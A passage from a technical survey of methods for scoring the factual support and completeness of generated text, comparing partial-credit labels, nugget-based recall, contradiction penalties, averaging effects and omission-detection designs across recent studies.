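FActScore splits sentences into separate claims because Min and colleagues considered a label for partly supported sentences too subjective. A partly supported sentence still gets partial credit, but the credit comes from counting its supported claims, so nobody has to judge how serious the unsupported part is.

The drawback is that the amount of credit depends on how the splitter divides the claim. If it also listed "The company had revenue", the precision of the claim about exports would rise from 3/4 to 4/5. Splitting also doesn't help with some partial matches, because they have no natural parts. If a source gives an engine's size as 269 cubic inches and the summary says "between 250 and 300", the source supports the claim, but the claim conveys the key fact only loosely.

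A partial label can cover such cases, and it isn't always hard for annotators to apply. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examines how well LLMs support their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Two annotators labelled 70 claim-quotation pairs as fully supported, partially supported or neither. They agreed on 64 pairs, for a kappa of 0.85. Agreement with an LLM judge was similar, with kappas of 0.86 for one annotator and 0.81 for the other. Whenever the judge disagreed with an annotator, it gave the lower label. The task was probably easier than most because each claim had only one quotation as evidence.

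In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) used four labels for claims that peer reviewers had made about research papers. Two annotators labelled 300 of the claims and reached a kappa of about 0.96. Two language models labelled all 800 claims twice, once from the discussion between reviewers and authors and once from the paper, and a person settled disagreements between the models. The labels still depended heavily on which evidence was used.

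| Evidence | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported | Not determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion with the authors | 217 | 310 | 189 | 84 |
| The paper itself | 207 | 93 | 141 | 359 |

Only 175 of the 800 claims got the same label both times, barely more than the 163 or so expected by chance. This is probably because authors often concede part of a criticism, which makes the claim look partly right, even though the paper may not address it. Annotators can therefore agree almost perfectly on which claims one source of evidence partly supports, and still label the claims differently when they use another.

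In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) checked whether the body of a Wikipedia article supports the claims in its introduction, and whether the cited sources support the claims in the body. They rated support on a scale from −1 to 1 instead of using labels.

- **1:** The evidence fully supports the claim.
- **Between 0 and 1:** The claim is probably true in part. Some evidence is missing, but no part is likely to be false.
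- **0:** The claim is as likely to be true as false.
- **Between −1 and 0:** The claim must be false, although some parts are probably true.
- **−1:** The evidence fully refutes the claim.

The scale separates missing evidence from contradiction, which a single "partial" label can't do. If the source gives a 12% rise in revenue for 2025 but no cause, "Revenue rose 12% in 2025 because of exports" would get a positive score because only the cause is unsupported. "Revenue rose 21% in 2025" would get a negative score because it contradicts the source's figure, even though the year and direction are right.

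The worked examples in their instructions show how fine the distinctions are. The claim that an art historian gave a lecture in 2015 scores 0.5 against an announcement that gives the day and month but not the year. The claim that the actor Raj Kapoor spent about a month in hospital scores −0.1 against a report that he collapsed, was rushed to hospital and could not be saved. Walden and colleagues count any score of 0 or below as unsupported, so another reader, who might well choose 0.1, would keep this claim out of that category. By that rule, 19.3% of the claims in introductions and 26.5% of those in article bodies are unsupported.

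In a pilot with 160 claims, agreement among the researchers' own scores was only 0.54 (alpha). Adding scores from GPT-4o-mini raised it to 0.65, but the researchers had chosen the model's prompt based on how well its scores matched the human ones. The scale may not be the only reason for the low agreement, since annotators also picked their own evidence, up to three sentences per claim, and often picked different sentences.

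| Treatment | Study | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Split claims, no partial label | Min and colleagues | 88% to 96% of labels |
| Three labels | *Verifiable by Construction* | kappa 0.85 |
| Four labels | Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues | kappa about 0.96 |
| Scale from −1 to 1 | Walden and colleagues | alpha 0.54 |

These tasks differ too much to rank the treatments by their figures. Still, the figures suggest that a partial label can be reliable when the instructions and evidence are clear. There is less support for a 21-step scale, and most scores on Wikipedia claims were close to 0 or 1 anyway.

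### Three labels in AutoNuggetizer

AutoNuggetizer applies a partial label to recall. It updates Voorhees's nugget method of 2003, which allowed only yes-or-no verdicts. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, tested it at TREC in 2024, where systems answered 301 queries from Bing's search logs in up to 400 words each. The program uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in three steps:

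1. GPT-4o reads the relevant passages and builds a list of up to 30 nuggets, each no more than 12 words long.
2. It labels each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is worth having but not essential. The program keeps the 20 most important.
3. It reads an answer and labels each nugget as supported, partially supported or not supported.

"Supported" here means that the answer conveys the nugget. The method doesn't check whether anything else in the answer is true.

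An earlier report by Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, gives both lenient and strict scores:

lenient score = (supported + 0.5 × partially supported) ÷ all nuggets

strict score = supported ÷ all nuggets

Both scores can cover all the nuggets or only the vital ones. A weighted version counts each okay nugget half as much as a vital one. The report's example is an answer to a query about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. GPT-4o labeled four of the nine vital nuggets as supported, three as partially supported and two as missing. It labeled two of the six okay nuggets as supported and four as partially supported.

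| Nuggets counted | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.5/15 = 0.63 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| Vital only | 5.5/9 = 0.61 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Weighted | 7.5/12 = 0.63 | 5/12 = 0.42 |

The main score at TREC was the strict score for vital nuggets, and the 2025 paper drops the lenient scores. Under strict scoring, a partially supported nugget counts the same as a missing one, which in effect restores the yes-or-no decision of 2003.

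GPT-4o labelled the nugget about exchanging slaves for firearms as only partially supported, although the answer lists guns among the goods that rulers received. An assessor from NIST, which runs TREC, judged the same answer against an edited list of nuggets and labelled a nearly identical one as supported. GPT-4o labelled another nugget, that rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts, as supported, but the assessor labelled it as not supported. The partial label seems natural here because the answer mentions the coast but not the forts, yet neither used it.

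In general, GPT-4o used the partial label far more often than the assessors did:

| Nugget list | Labels from | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by assessors | Assessors | 35.6% | 6.6% | 57.9% |
| | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 18.7% | 54.1% |
| Written by assessors | Assessors | 33.6% | 3.5% | 62.9% |
| | GPT-4o | 24.6% | 17.6% | 57.8% |

This tendency lowers GPT-4o's scores under strict scoring. Over all the nuggets in the table, its strict recall is 8 to 9 points below the assessors'. Half credit shrinks the gap to about 2 points, but it doesn't make the individual labels more accurate. Pradeep and colleagues caution that a different prompt might change how often the model assigns the partial label. They also couldn't measure how often two people would agree on that label, because only one assessor handled each query.

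The constant strictness does little harm to rankings. Kendall's tau compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For 45 sets of answers, tau was 0.89 between the fully automatic ranking and the ranking from edited nuggets and human labels. When assessors wrote the nuggets from scratch, tau was 0.73, partly because this test covered only 20 queries.

For single queries, the average tau was much lower, between 0.36 and 0.54 depending on the comparison. When GPT-4o labelled answers against the edited list instead of its own, the average for vital nuggets rose from 0.49 to 0.66, so much of the disagreement over single queries must come from which nuggets are on the list. The researchers consider the automatic version inadequate for finding what is wrong with a single answer.

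Other systems have adopted half credit. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, trained a small model to assign the three labels, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. Training raised its average F1 over the labels from 0.57 to 0.70, measured against labels from another language model. For questions with a single name as the answer, they removed the partial label because it hardly ever applied. Their method labels each paragraph separately and keeps the highest label, so a nugget split across two paragraphs would get only half credit, even though the answer conveys all of it.

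In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) combine partial credit with importance weights from 1 to 3. They measure how much a search improves when the system first asks the user clarifying questions. Absolute scores varied with the model that judged coverage, but the improvement appeared with all three judges.

### GAMUT and the cost of a contradiction

A vague answer that gets half credit scores higher than a missing one. AutoNuggetizer's scores give zero for both wrong and missing answers, although a wrong answer is arguably worse. GAMUT, a Meta benchmark introduced in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026), penalizes wrong answers. It is built from 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about an object in view, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it.

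They object to plain lists of key facts because many questions have no fixed list. If someone asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, a good answer names several, but no particular dish is essential. GAMUT therefore describes a good answer with five types of item, and fixed rules turn each item into simple checks:

| Item type | Content | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | One fact | One |
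| Strict list | A set in which every member is required | One per member |
| Flexible list | A pool of acceptable options | One or two for a minimum number, plus extra credit for more |
| Process | Steps in a meaningful order | One per step, plus one or two for the order |
| Relationship | A link or contrast between things | One for the related thing and one per aspect of the link |

A list or process can also have a "meta-insight", a pattern across its members, which becomes one more check. Each item belongs to one of three importance tiers, Answer-Critical, Valuable or Context. Optional details usually drop one tier. For example, an Answer-Critical list of seven dishes produces one Answer-Critical check for naming at least two dishes and one Valuable check for each dish. For lists of more than seven options, GAMUT sets a few higher targets instead of checking each option. Questions have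 an average of 15.2 checks, of which 5.9 are Answer-Critical, 5.8 Valuable and 3.5 Context.

The paper describes the checks as binary, but the judge, an LLM, chooses from four verdicts. If the check requires the plant species *Daviesia longifolia*, the verdicts would be:

- **Meets:** The answer names the species.
- **Partially meets:** It names only the genus, *Daviesia*.
- **Missing:** It doesn't identify the plant.
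- **Contradicts:** It names a plant from another genus.

Small rounding differences don't matter. For an engine of 269 cubic inches, "around 270" meets the check, "between 250 and 300" partially meets it, and "340" contradicts it.

The score for a tier is:

tier score = (M + 0.5 × P − 2 × C) ÷ (M + P + S + 2 × C)

Here M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks that the answer meets, partially meets, misses and contradicts. A contradiction subtracts two points from the numerator and also counts as two checks in the denominator, which keeps the score between −1 and 1. Suppose a tier has ten checks, with 5 met, 2 partially met, 2 missing and 1 contradicted:

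tier score = (5 + 1 − 2) ÷ (5 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 4/11 = 0.36

If the contradicted item were merely missing, the score would be 6/10 = 0.60. The overall score weights the tiers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If this were the Answer-Critical tier and the other two each scored 0.60, the contradiction would lower the overall score from 0.60 to 0.46.

Such a penalty changes when a guess is worthwhile. Suppose the model is unsure about the tenth item in the example:

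| What the model writes | Tier score |
|---|---|
| The correct detail | 0.70 |
| A vague but correct statement | 0.65 |
| Nothing | 0.60 |
| A wrong detail | 0.36 |

On average, a specific answer scores higher than no answer only if it has at least a 70% chance of being right, and higher than a vague answer only if that chance is at least 85%. In the bridge example, F1 rewarded a guess at the closing date when the chance of being right was better than about one in three. GAMUT's rule encourages a model that is unsure of the species to name only the genus, which is probably what a careful reader would want.

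However, the penalty applies only to what the checks cover. Naming a dish outside the list of seven doesn't change the score, even if the dish is invented. GAMUT therefore measures recall, with a penalty for contradicting key facts, and doesn't replace a measure of precision.

Chen and colleagues tested 14 models. The table shows seven of them, with the share of checks that received each verdict.

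| Model | GAMUT score | Met | Partially met | Missing | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 55.2% | 11.5% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 45.3% | 13.5% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8% | 52.1% | 11.5% | 30.5% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 39.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 29.7% | 12.6% | 54.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0% | 39.4% | 12.1% | 39.8% | 8.7% |
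| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1% | 14.2% | 9.2% | 68.3% | 8.3% |

Every model omits far more than it contradicts, but the penalty for contradictions still affects the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro meets more checks than Claude Opus 4.8 but contradicts more than twice as many. Gemini would lead by about 6 points on these overall shares if contradictions were scored as omissions, but the penalty puts Opus ahead by about 2. The penalty also moves GPT-4o above Qwen3-VL 235B.

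The models lost some points because they didn't recognize the object, not because they lacked knowledge about it. When the researchers named the object in the question and removed the photo, every model improved by 7 to 22 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 73.7%, and Opus 4.8 fell from third place to fifth.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the main judge. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same answers, the ranking of all 14 models was identical and no score moved by more than 1.8 points. Qwen3-VL 235B gave scores 4 to 11 points higher but a similar order. The judges apparently don't favour their own answers. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and checks before people revised them, and Gemini models got the two highest scores. In FactRBench, models that had helped write the list of key facts had an advantage, and changing the judge can't rule out the same effect here.

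### Averaging as hidden partial credit

Even when every verdict is yes or no, averaging them gives partial credit. If one sentence in a three-sentence summary is false, the average is 0.67, while the minimum is 0. Most definitions of a faithful summary imply using the minimum, since one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful.

How claim scores are combined can greatly change a result. Walden and colleagues measured how well cited sources support the sentences that back up a Wikipedia introduction. Each sentence contains several claims, which are scored separately. Average support was 0.41 when they averaged the claim scores in each sentence and 0.12 when they multiplied them. Like taking the minimum, multiplying gives zero if any claim scores zero. It also penalizes many small doubts. For example, four claims that score 0.8 each have a mean of 0.80 but a product of 0.41.

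People who grade whole summaries may unintentionally average their judgments of the individual sentences. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested this on four benchmarks that label each summary faithful or unfaithful. They had five small open language models judge every sentence separately, then compared the minimum and the mean of those verdicts with the summary's label.

If the judge were perfect and the annotators applied the strict rule, the minimum would match the labels exactly and the mean would not. So if the mean correlates with the labels at least as well as the minimum does, the annotators probably weren't applying the strict rule. But judge errors could produce the same result, because one wrongly rejected sentence changes the minimum to 0 and barely affects the mean. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how many errors the test could tolerate on each benchmark,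 and labelled 492 sentences by hand to check that the judges made fewer.

These are the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge:

| Benchmark | Sentences per summary | Minimum | Mean | Judges for which the mean was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

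The difference is clear only on HaluEval, which has 20,000 examples and a margin of error of about 0.01. On the other three benchmarks, the margins for this judge are 0.06 to 0.09, larger than the differences. But a small difference doesn't rule out averaging, because the mean led by only 0.03 in a simulation of AggreFact-CNN in which 60% of the labels came from averaging.

The two benchmarks with unanimous results also have weaknesses. HaluEval includes reference summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, so its "faithful" labels may reflect where a summary came from more than a check of each sentence. In the hand-labelled sample from AggreFact-Other, over half of the sentences were fragments or otherwise unclear, which left only 28. The weakest judge got eight of them wrong, and two more errors would have put it over the limit. Only one of the 25 summaries in that sample mixed faithful and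 unfaithful sentences, and the minimum and the mean differ only for such summaries.

The manual audit is more convincing. The researchers looked for summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five judges had rejected at least one sentence, then checked up to 25 of them per benchmark against the source.

| Benchmark | "Faithful" summaries that all five judges questioned | Rejected sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
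|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

In summaries labeled "faithful", 61 of the 78 sentences contained real errors. The audit can't show whether annotators forgave these errors or missed them. Either way, they applied the label more loosely than the strict definition allows.

This matters for metrics validated on whole-summary labels. If a metric correctly rejects a summary for its one false sentence but the label is "faithful", the metric loses accuracy. A metric that averages over sentences can match the label and appear better, even if it is worse at finding errors. Both AggreFact sets are part of LLM-AggreFact, the collection used to test MiniCheck. MiniCheck became slightly less accurate there when every fact in a sentence had to pass, and some of that loss may come from lenient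 labels rather than wrong verdicts. Models trained on such labels could also learn to accept long, mostly correct summaries.

Labelling sentences instead of summaries reduces the problem but may not remove it. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on two datasets with human labels for each sentence and split the sentences into smaller claims. The mean again had a higher correlation than the minimum for every judge on both datasets. A safer way to validate a strict metric is to have people label individual claims and then derive the summary's label from them by a fixed rule.

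## Which text to split when looking for omissions

A claim-level metric labels only the claims on its list, so the choice of text to split determines which errors it can find. Splitting the summary misses omissions because the list contains only claims the summary makes. Splitting the reference gives a list of what the summary should contain, so the metric can find omissions but not unsupported additions.

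Suppose the bridge report has three key facts: the bridge closed on 3 March, a pier has a crack, and repairs will take six months. A short summary reads, "The bridge, the oldest in the county, closed on 3 March."

| Text that the metric splits | Items on the list | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The bridge closed on 3 March. | Supported |
| | The bridge is the oldest in the county. | Not supported |
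| Key facts | The bridge closed on 3 March. | Conveyed |
| | A pier has a crack. | Missing |
| | Repairs will take six months. | Missing |

Even a perfect verifier would never check the crack if it used the first list, or the claim about the county if it used the second.

Two-way methods therefore split both texts and run the check twice. *MAIRA-2* (2024), which presents a system for writing radiology reports, checks each sentence of the generated report against the human-written report to get precision, then each sentence of the human-written report against the generated one to get recall. Dua and colleagues do the same with claims instead of sentences, and they always give the verifier the whole opposite summary.

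### Asking whether anything is missing

A judge that reads both texts whole could in principle find both kinds of error without a list, but language models have been much worse at finding omissions than additions. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked for the missing lines. On poems, three models from that year had F1 scores between 30% and 74%. When the researchers instead inserted lines for the models to find, all three scored close to 99.5%.

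That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would look out of place in a poem even without the original. A second test, which marked each gap with a placeholder, is more convincing. The placeholders improved performance by 35.7% on average, although the models had the same original text as before. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models' attention mechanism, which links each word to other words in the input, has nothing to link to where text is absent. Someone checking a summary can't add such placeholders without knowing what is missing.

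Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar gap with clinical notes. They tested eight judge designs on 495 pairs of notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single planted error. The judges scored each whole note against the transcript of the consultation. When the error was added or altered content, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, the figure was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

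Four of the eight designs had instructions to check only whether the transcript supported the note, so their poor results on omissions are unsurprising. The four whose instructions also covered missing information reached only 54% to 63%. In about a fifth of the omission pairs, the note still stated the fact in full elsewhere, which made the test harder than necessary. When the fact was completely gone, the best design reached 69%.

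### Four designs on the same answers

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, by Xinran Zhang, gives the most direct comparison of ways to split text. An LLM judge receives a question, a reference answer and the answer under test, and returns one verdict: supported, partially supported (correct but incomplete) or unsupported. Each of the four judge designs uses a single prompt.

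| Design | What the judge does before giving a verdict |
|---|---|
| Split the answer | Lists the answer's claims and checks each against the reference |
| Split nothing | Considers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail together |
| Split the reference | Lists the reference's claims and checks whether the answer covers each |
| Split both | Makes and checks both lists |

No existing dataset had suitable labels, so Zhang constructed them. Each of three datasets supplied 200 questions, with two answers per question, for 400 rows per dataset. One answer was always a word-for-word copy of the reference, with the label "supported". The other depended on the dataset:

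- TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. The second answer is usually the misconception itself, and its label is "unsupported".
- ASQA has ambiguous questions whose reference answers cover several readings. The second answer covers the first half of those readings, and its label is "partially supported".
- QAMPARI has questions with a list of correct answers. The second answer gives the first half of the list, again with the label "partially supported".

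One ASQA question is when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference gives 28 July 1923 as the start of work and 26 October 1928 as the start of work on the arch. The incomplete answer gives only the first date. When Claude Opus 4.6 split the answer, it missed the omission and returned "supported". It returned "partially supported" when it split the reference and when it split neither text.

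The table gives the share of correct verdicts. Zhang tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only two of the designs.

| Dataset | Judge | Split the answer | Split nothing | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | | |
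| QAMPARI | Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 92.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 99.5% | | |
| TruthfulQA | Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 94.5% | | |

When GPT-4.1 and Gemini split the answer, they scored little better on ASQA than the 50% a judge would get by calling every answer supported. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers this way, but 87% when it split the reference. Splitting the reference instead raised Gemini's rate from 12.5% to 74.5% and Opus's from 55.5% to 95%.

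Every design did well on QAMPARI, probably because the reference is already a list of short names. A judge doesn't need to split anything to see that half of them are missing.

The main prompt for splitting the answer did not mention completeness, which might have explained its weakness on ASQA. So Zhang tested 50 rows with a version that explicitly asked for completeness. Opus still got 78%, compared with 88% to 94% for three prompts that didn't split anything. Allowing longer output didn't help either.

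Another check on the same rows suggests that the list format itself causes some of the loss in accuracy. Zhang told the judge not to split the answer, but had it return its notes under the same headings as the splitting design, such as "supported claims". Accuracy fell from 88% to 80% for Opus and from 72% to 62% for GPT-4.1, most of the way to the results with splitting. The sample is small, but a form with space only for the answer's claims may make the judge more likely to miss what the answer lacks.

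### Misconceptions reverse the order

On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer beat splitting nothing with all four judges, but the lead was clear only for Gemini and Sonnet, at about three points each. In one example, the answer says you have to drive on the right, while the reference says the side depends on the country. Opus labeled this answer unsupported when it split the answer, but partially supported when it split nothing. Judges seem to treat a contradiction more strictly when they check a single claim against the reference.

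Splitting the reference did about as well here, because an answer that gives a misconception also fails to convey the correct answer. But splitting the reference should fail when a complete answer has a false statement added, and none of the three datasets includes such an answer. The high scores in the third column of results therefore come from datasets that don't test the design's main weakness.

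Fox and colleagues tested that case. One of their methods lists the facts in the transcript and scores the note by the share of them it contains. Its results are nearly the reverse of those from the best judge that read the whole note.

| Method | Flawed note scored lower, omissions | Flawed note scored lower, additions and alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight whole-note designs | 63% | 94% |
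| Facts listed from the transcript | 80% | 66% |

Even the 66% probably reflects little ability to detect additions. Of the 202 pairs in the last column, 95 have an addition to the note and 107 have an altered fact, which the method can detect because it no longer matches the list. If the method guessed on the additions and did as well on alterations as on omissions, it would score about 66% overall.

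### Doing both in one call

Splitting both texts should combine the two strengths, but in Zhang's test it did not. On ASQA, this design was better than splitting nothing and clearly worse than splitting only the reference. With each judge, it did worse than reference splitting on at least 30 of the 200 questions and better on no more than five. It was also the most expensive design. These are the average numbers of tokens per verdict, input and output together, for the three judges that ran all four designs:

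| Dataset | Split the answer | Split nothing | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 517 | 442 | 568 | 764 |
| QAMPARI | 693 | 451 | 751 | 1,045 |
| TruthfulQA | 305 | 322 | 303 | 402 |

On ASQA, splitting the reference used 28% more tokens than splitting neither text. On QAMPARI, it used 66% more, with almost no improvement. Two separate calls, one for each text, would use about 1,085 tokens on ASQA, 42% more than the combined call.

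The combined design may have failed at the last step, in which the judge turns two lists into one verdict. Zhang scored only the verdict, so the list of missing claims may often have been right. An experiment by Fox and colleagues also suggests this. When they gave a whole-note judge a ready-made list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose only from 57% to 63%. Separate verdicts on each fact in a similar list reached 79%. The single prompt that Dejl and colleagues tested avoids this step because it returns the missing facts.

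A single call can still work if the model has a large reasoning budget. With such a budget, a prompt Fox and colleagues tested that told the model to list the transcript's facts and check each one got 67% on omissions and 98% on additions and alterations. A plain prompt that asked for a single score rose from 57% to 67% on omissions with the same budget, so most of the gain seems to come from the reasoning rather than the instruction to list facts. Separate verdicts on each fact were still better at identifying which note in a pair had the omission (80%). But when the methods had to flag individual notes, the listing prompt caught 36.9% of those with omissions, while the separate verdicts caught 24.6%. The listing prompt also wrongly flagged more sound notes, 6.2% compared with 2.7%.

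### What the constructed labels measure

ASQA's incomplete answers were made by mechanically cutting full answers in half, and the missing half may not matter to the person asking. Zhang labelled 60 rows by hand, 20 from each dataset, and agreed with the constructed labels on 51. The nine disagreements were all incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang considered supported, out of ten such answers in the sample. One of the nine gives the date on which the states ratified the 13th Amendment, which is what the question asks. It is labelled incomplete because the reference also covers the amendment's passage through Congress.

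The hand labels reverse the order of the designs:

| Judge | Labels | Split the answer | Split nothing | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constructed | 53 of 60 | 55 | 59 |
| | By hand | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Constructed | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| | By hand | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Constructed | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| | By hand | 55 | 53 | 52 |

These are small differences from one annotator, who may have known the judges' answers. They don't undermine the finding that splitting the reference exposes missing content. But a judge that treats everything in the reference as required will reject many answers that a reader would accept. Such a judge works best with a list of key facts from which someone has already removed unimportant details.

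A test on more natural answers is hard to interpret. Zhang had two models answer 50 ASQA questions and labelled all 100 answers "supported" without checking that they were complete. Judges that split the reference accepted between 19% and 36% of them, but many of the rejected answers may have been incomplete. The shortened versions were unreliable too, since in 25 of the 100 the program had removed nothing and only added a full stop.

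### Changing the source instead of reading the summary

All the methods above look for a source fact in the summary. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) instead changes the fact in the source and measures how much less probable the summary becomes. *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (2021) hides parts of the source and measures the same kind of change in probability, but uses it to find unsupported content.

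COVERAGE-TRACE relies on the probability that a language model assigns to each word, or part of a word, given the text before it. The model reads the source X, followed by a fixed summary S with T tokens, and the method averages the log-probabilities of the summary's tokens:

ℓ(S | X) = (1 ÷ T) × Σ log p(token t | X, earlier tokens of S)

The method then replaces one fact in the source to get an altered source X′ and repeats the calculation:

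shift = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

omission score = −(average shift over all the replacements)

If the summary states the fact, it no longer fits the altered source, so its probability falls and the shift is large. If the summary omits the fact, the change should make little difference. Here are two summaries with invented values, after changing "3 March" in the bridge report to "9 May":

| Summary | ℓ, original source | ℓ, altered source | Shift | Omission score |
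|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed on 3 March. | −1.10 | −1.45 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| The bridge has closed. | −1.30 | −1.32 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

The second summary has the higher score, which correctly suggests that it omits the date.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of summaries from QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts. Each pair consisted of the human-written original and a copy without the target fact. For example, "nearly three quarters of primary schools" became "a large share of primary schools". The target facts were quantities, qualifications, reasons for decisions, and a few dates, causes and comparisons. Each had up to three replacements in the source, such as "two thirds" or "one half".

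The results are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen summary with the omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Change to the source | Falcon 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available replacements of the fact | 0.825 | 0.802 | 0.764 | 0.814 |
| One replacement | 0.779 | 0.756 | 0.713 | 0.764 |
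| Fact deleted | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.731 | 0.764 |
| Replacement belonging to another example | 0.533 | 0.553 | 0.543 | 0.533 |
| Unrelated passage deleted | 0.493 | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.527 |
| One replacement, adjusted for paraphrase | 0.610 | 0.594 | 0.591 | 0.624 |

Among the other methods, a small entailment model that checked whether the summary entailed the fact did best, at 0.640. The near-chance results in the fourth and fifth rows show that the score responds to the target fact rather than to edits in general. Deleting the fact works about as well as replacing it with one alternative, so the method may not need a plausible alternative.

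The last row shows the most serious problem. A summary often repeats words from its source, so rewording the source can make the summary less probable even if the facts stay the same. The researchers measured the shift from rewordings meant to preserve the meaning and subtracted it from the shift caused by the changed fact. This left an AUROC of about 0.6, no better than the entailment model and close to the 0.609 they got by counting how many of the fact's words appear in the summary. In one example, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source gave the right order, but changing it to "straightforward" reversed the order. Subtracting one noisy measurement from another adds noise, so the adjusted figure may be somewhat too low, but much of the original signal still seems to come from shared wording.

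The entailment model is also a weak baseline. None of the other methods used a current frontier model, although one could be asked directly whether "a large share" conveys "nearly three quarters". An automatic check of the test set found construction errors in 12 of the 80 pairs, such as a fact that the source stated twice but the program changed only once. Without those pairs, the results were almost the same, at 0.749 to 0.821. Other pairs are questionable, such as one that treats "online access" as omitting "the internet", although most readers would regard the two as the same fact.

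COVERAGE-TRACE still needs someone to list the facts, so it can't detect additions any better than other methods that split the reference. It also needs a model with accessible token probabilities, and it takes one run for the original source plus one for each replacement. Checking 12 key facts with three replacements each would take 37 runs per summary. For now, it is more useful as a supplement to direct checking than as a substitute.

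### Reporting the two errors separately

A report that keeps omissions and unsupported additions apart needs two lists, each with its own total. For summary A, the bridge summary with 8 claims and 12 key facts, it would look like this:

| List | Verdict | Number | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the summary | Supported | 6 | |
| | Contradicted | 1 | Closing date |
| | Not in the source | 1 | Oldest bridge in the county |
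| Key facts | Conveyed | 6 | |
| | Misstated | 1 | Closing date |
| | Never mentioned | 5 | Each fact by name, with its importance |

Precision and recall can be calculated from these counts, and a reader can see that the closing date appears twice because of a single mistake. The two totals also show how many claims and facts each percentage covers.

The report should also state who or what wrote the list of key facts, because a fact missing from that list can never count as an omission. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models are better at judging whether an item belongs on a list than at writing the complete list. When models reviewed answer keys with planted errors, they found wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and allowing that reasoning closed the gap when a simple rule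 defined the list. No such rule defines what matters in an inspection report, so asking a model to check its own list is unlikely to be enough. Comparing lists that several people or models wrote independently would probably reveal more of the missing facts.

A list of the missing facts is more useful than an average score. In one of the tests by Fox and colleagues, sound notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with a planted omission contained 92.9%. The averages are close because one missing fact out of about 38 barely changes the score. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on this average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact, using the same verdicts, caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, but still missed most of the notes with omissions.

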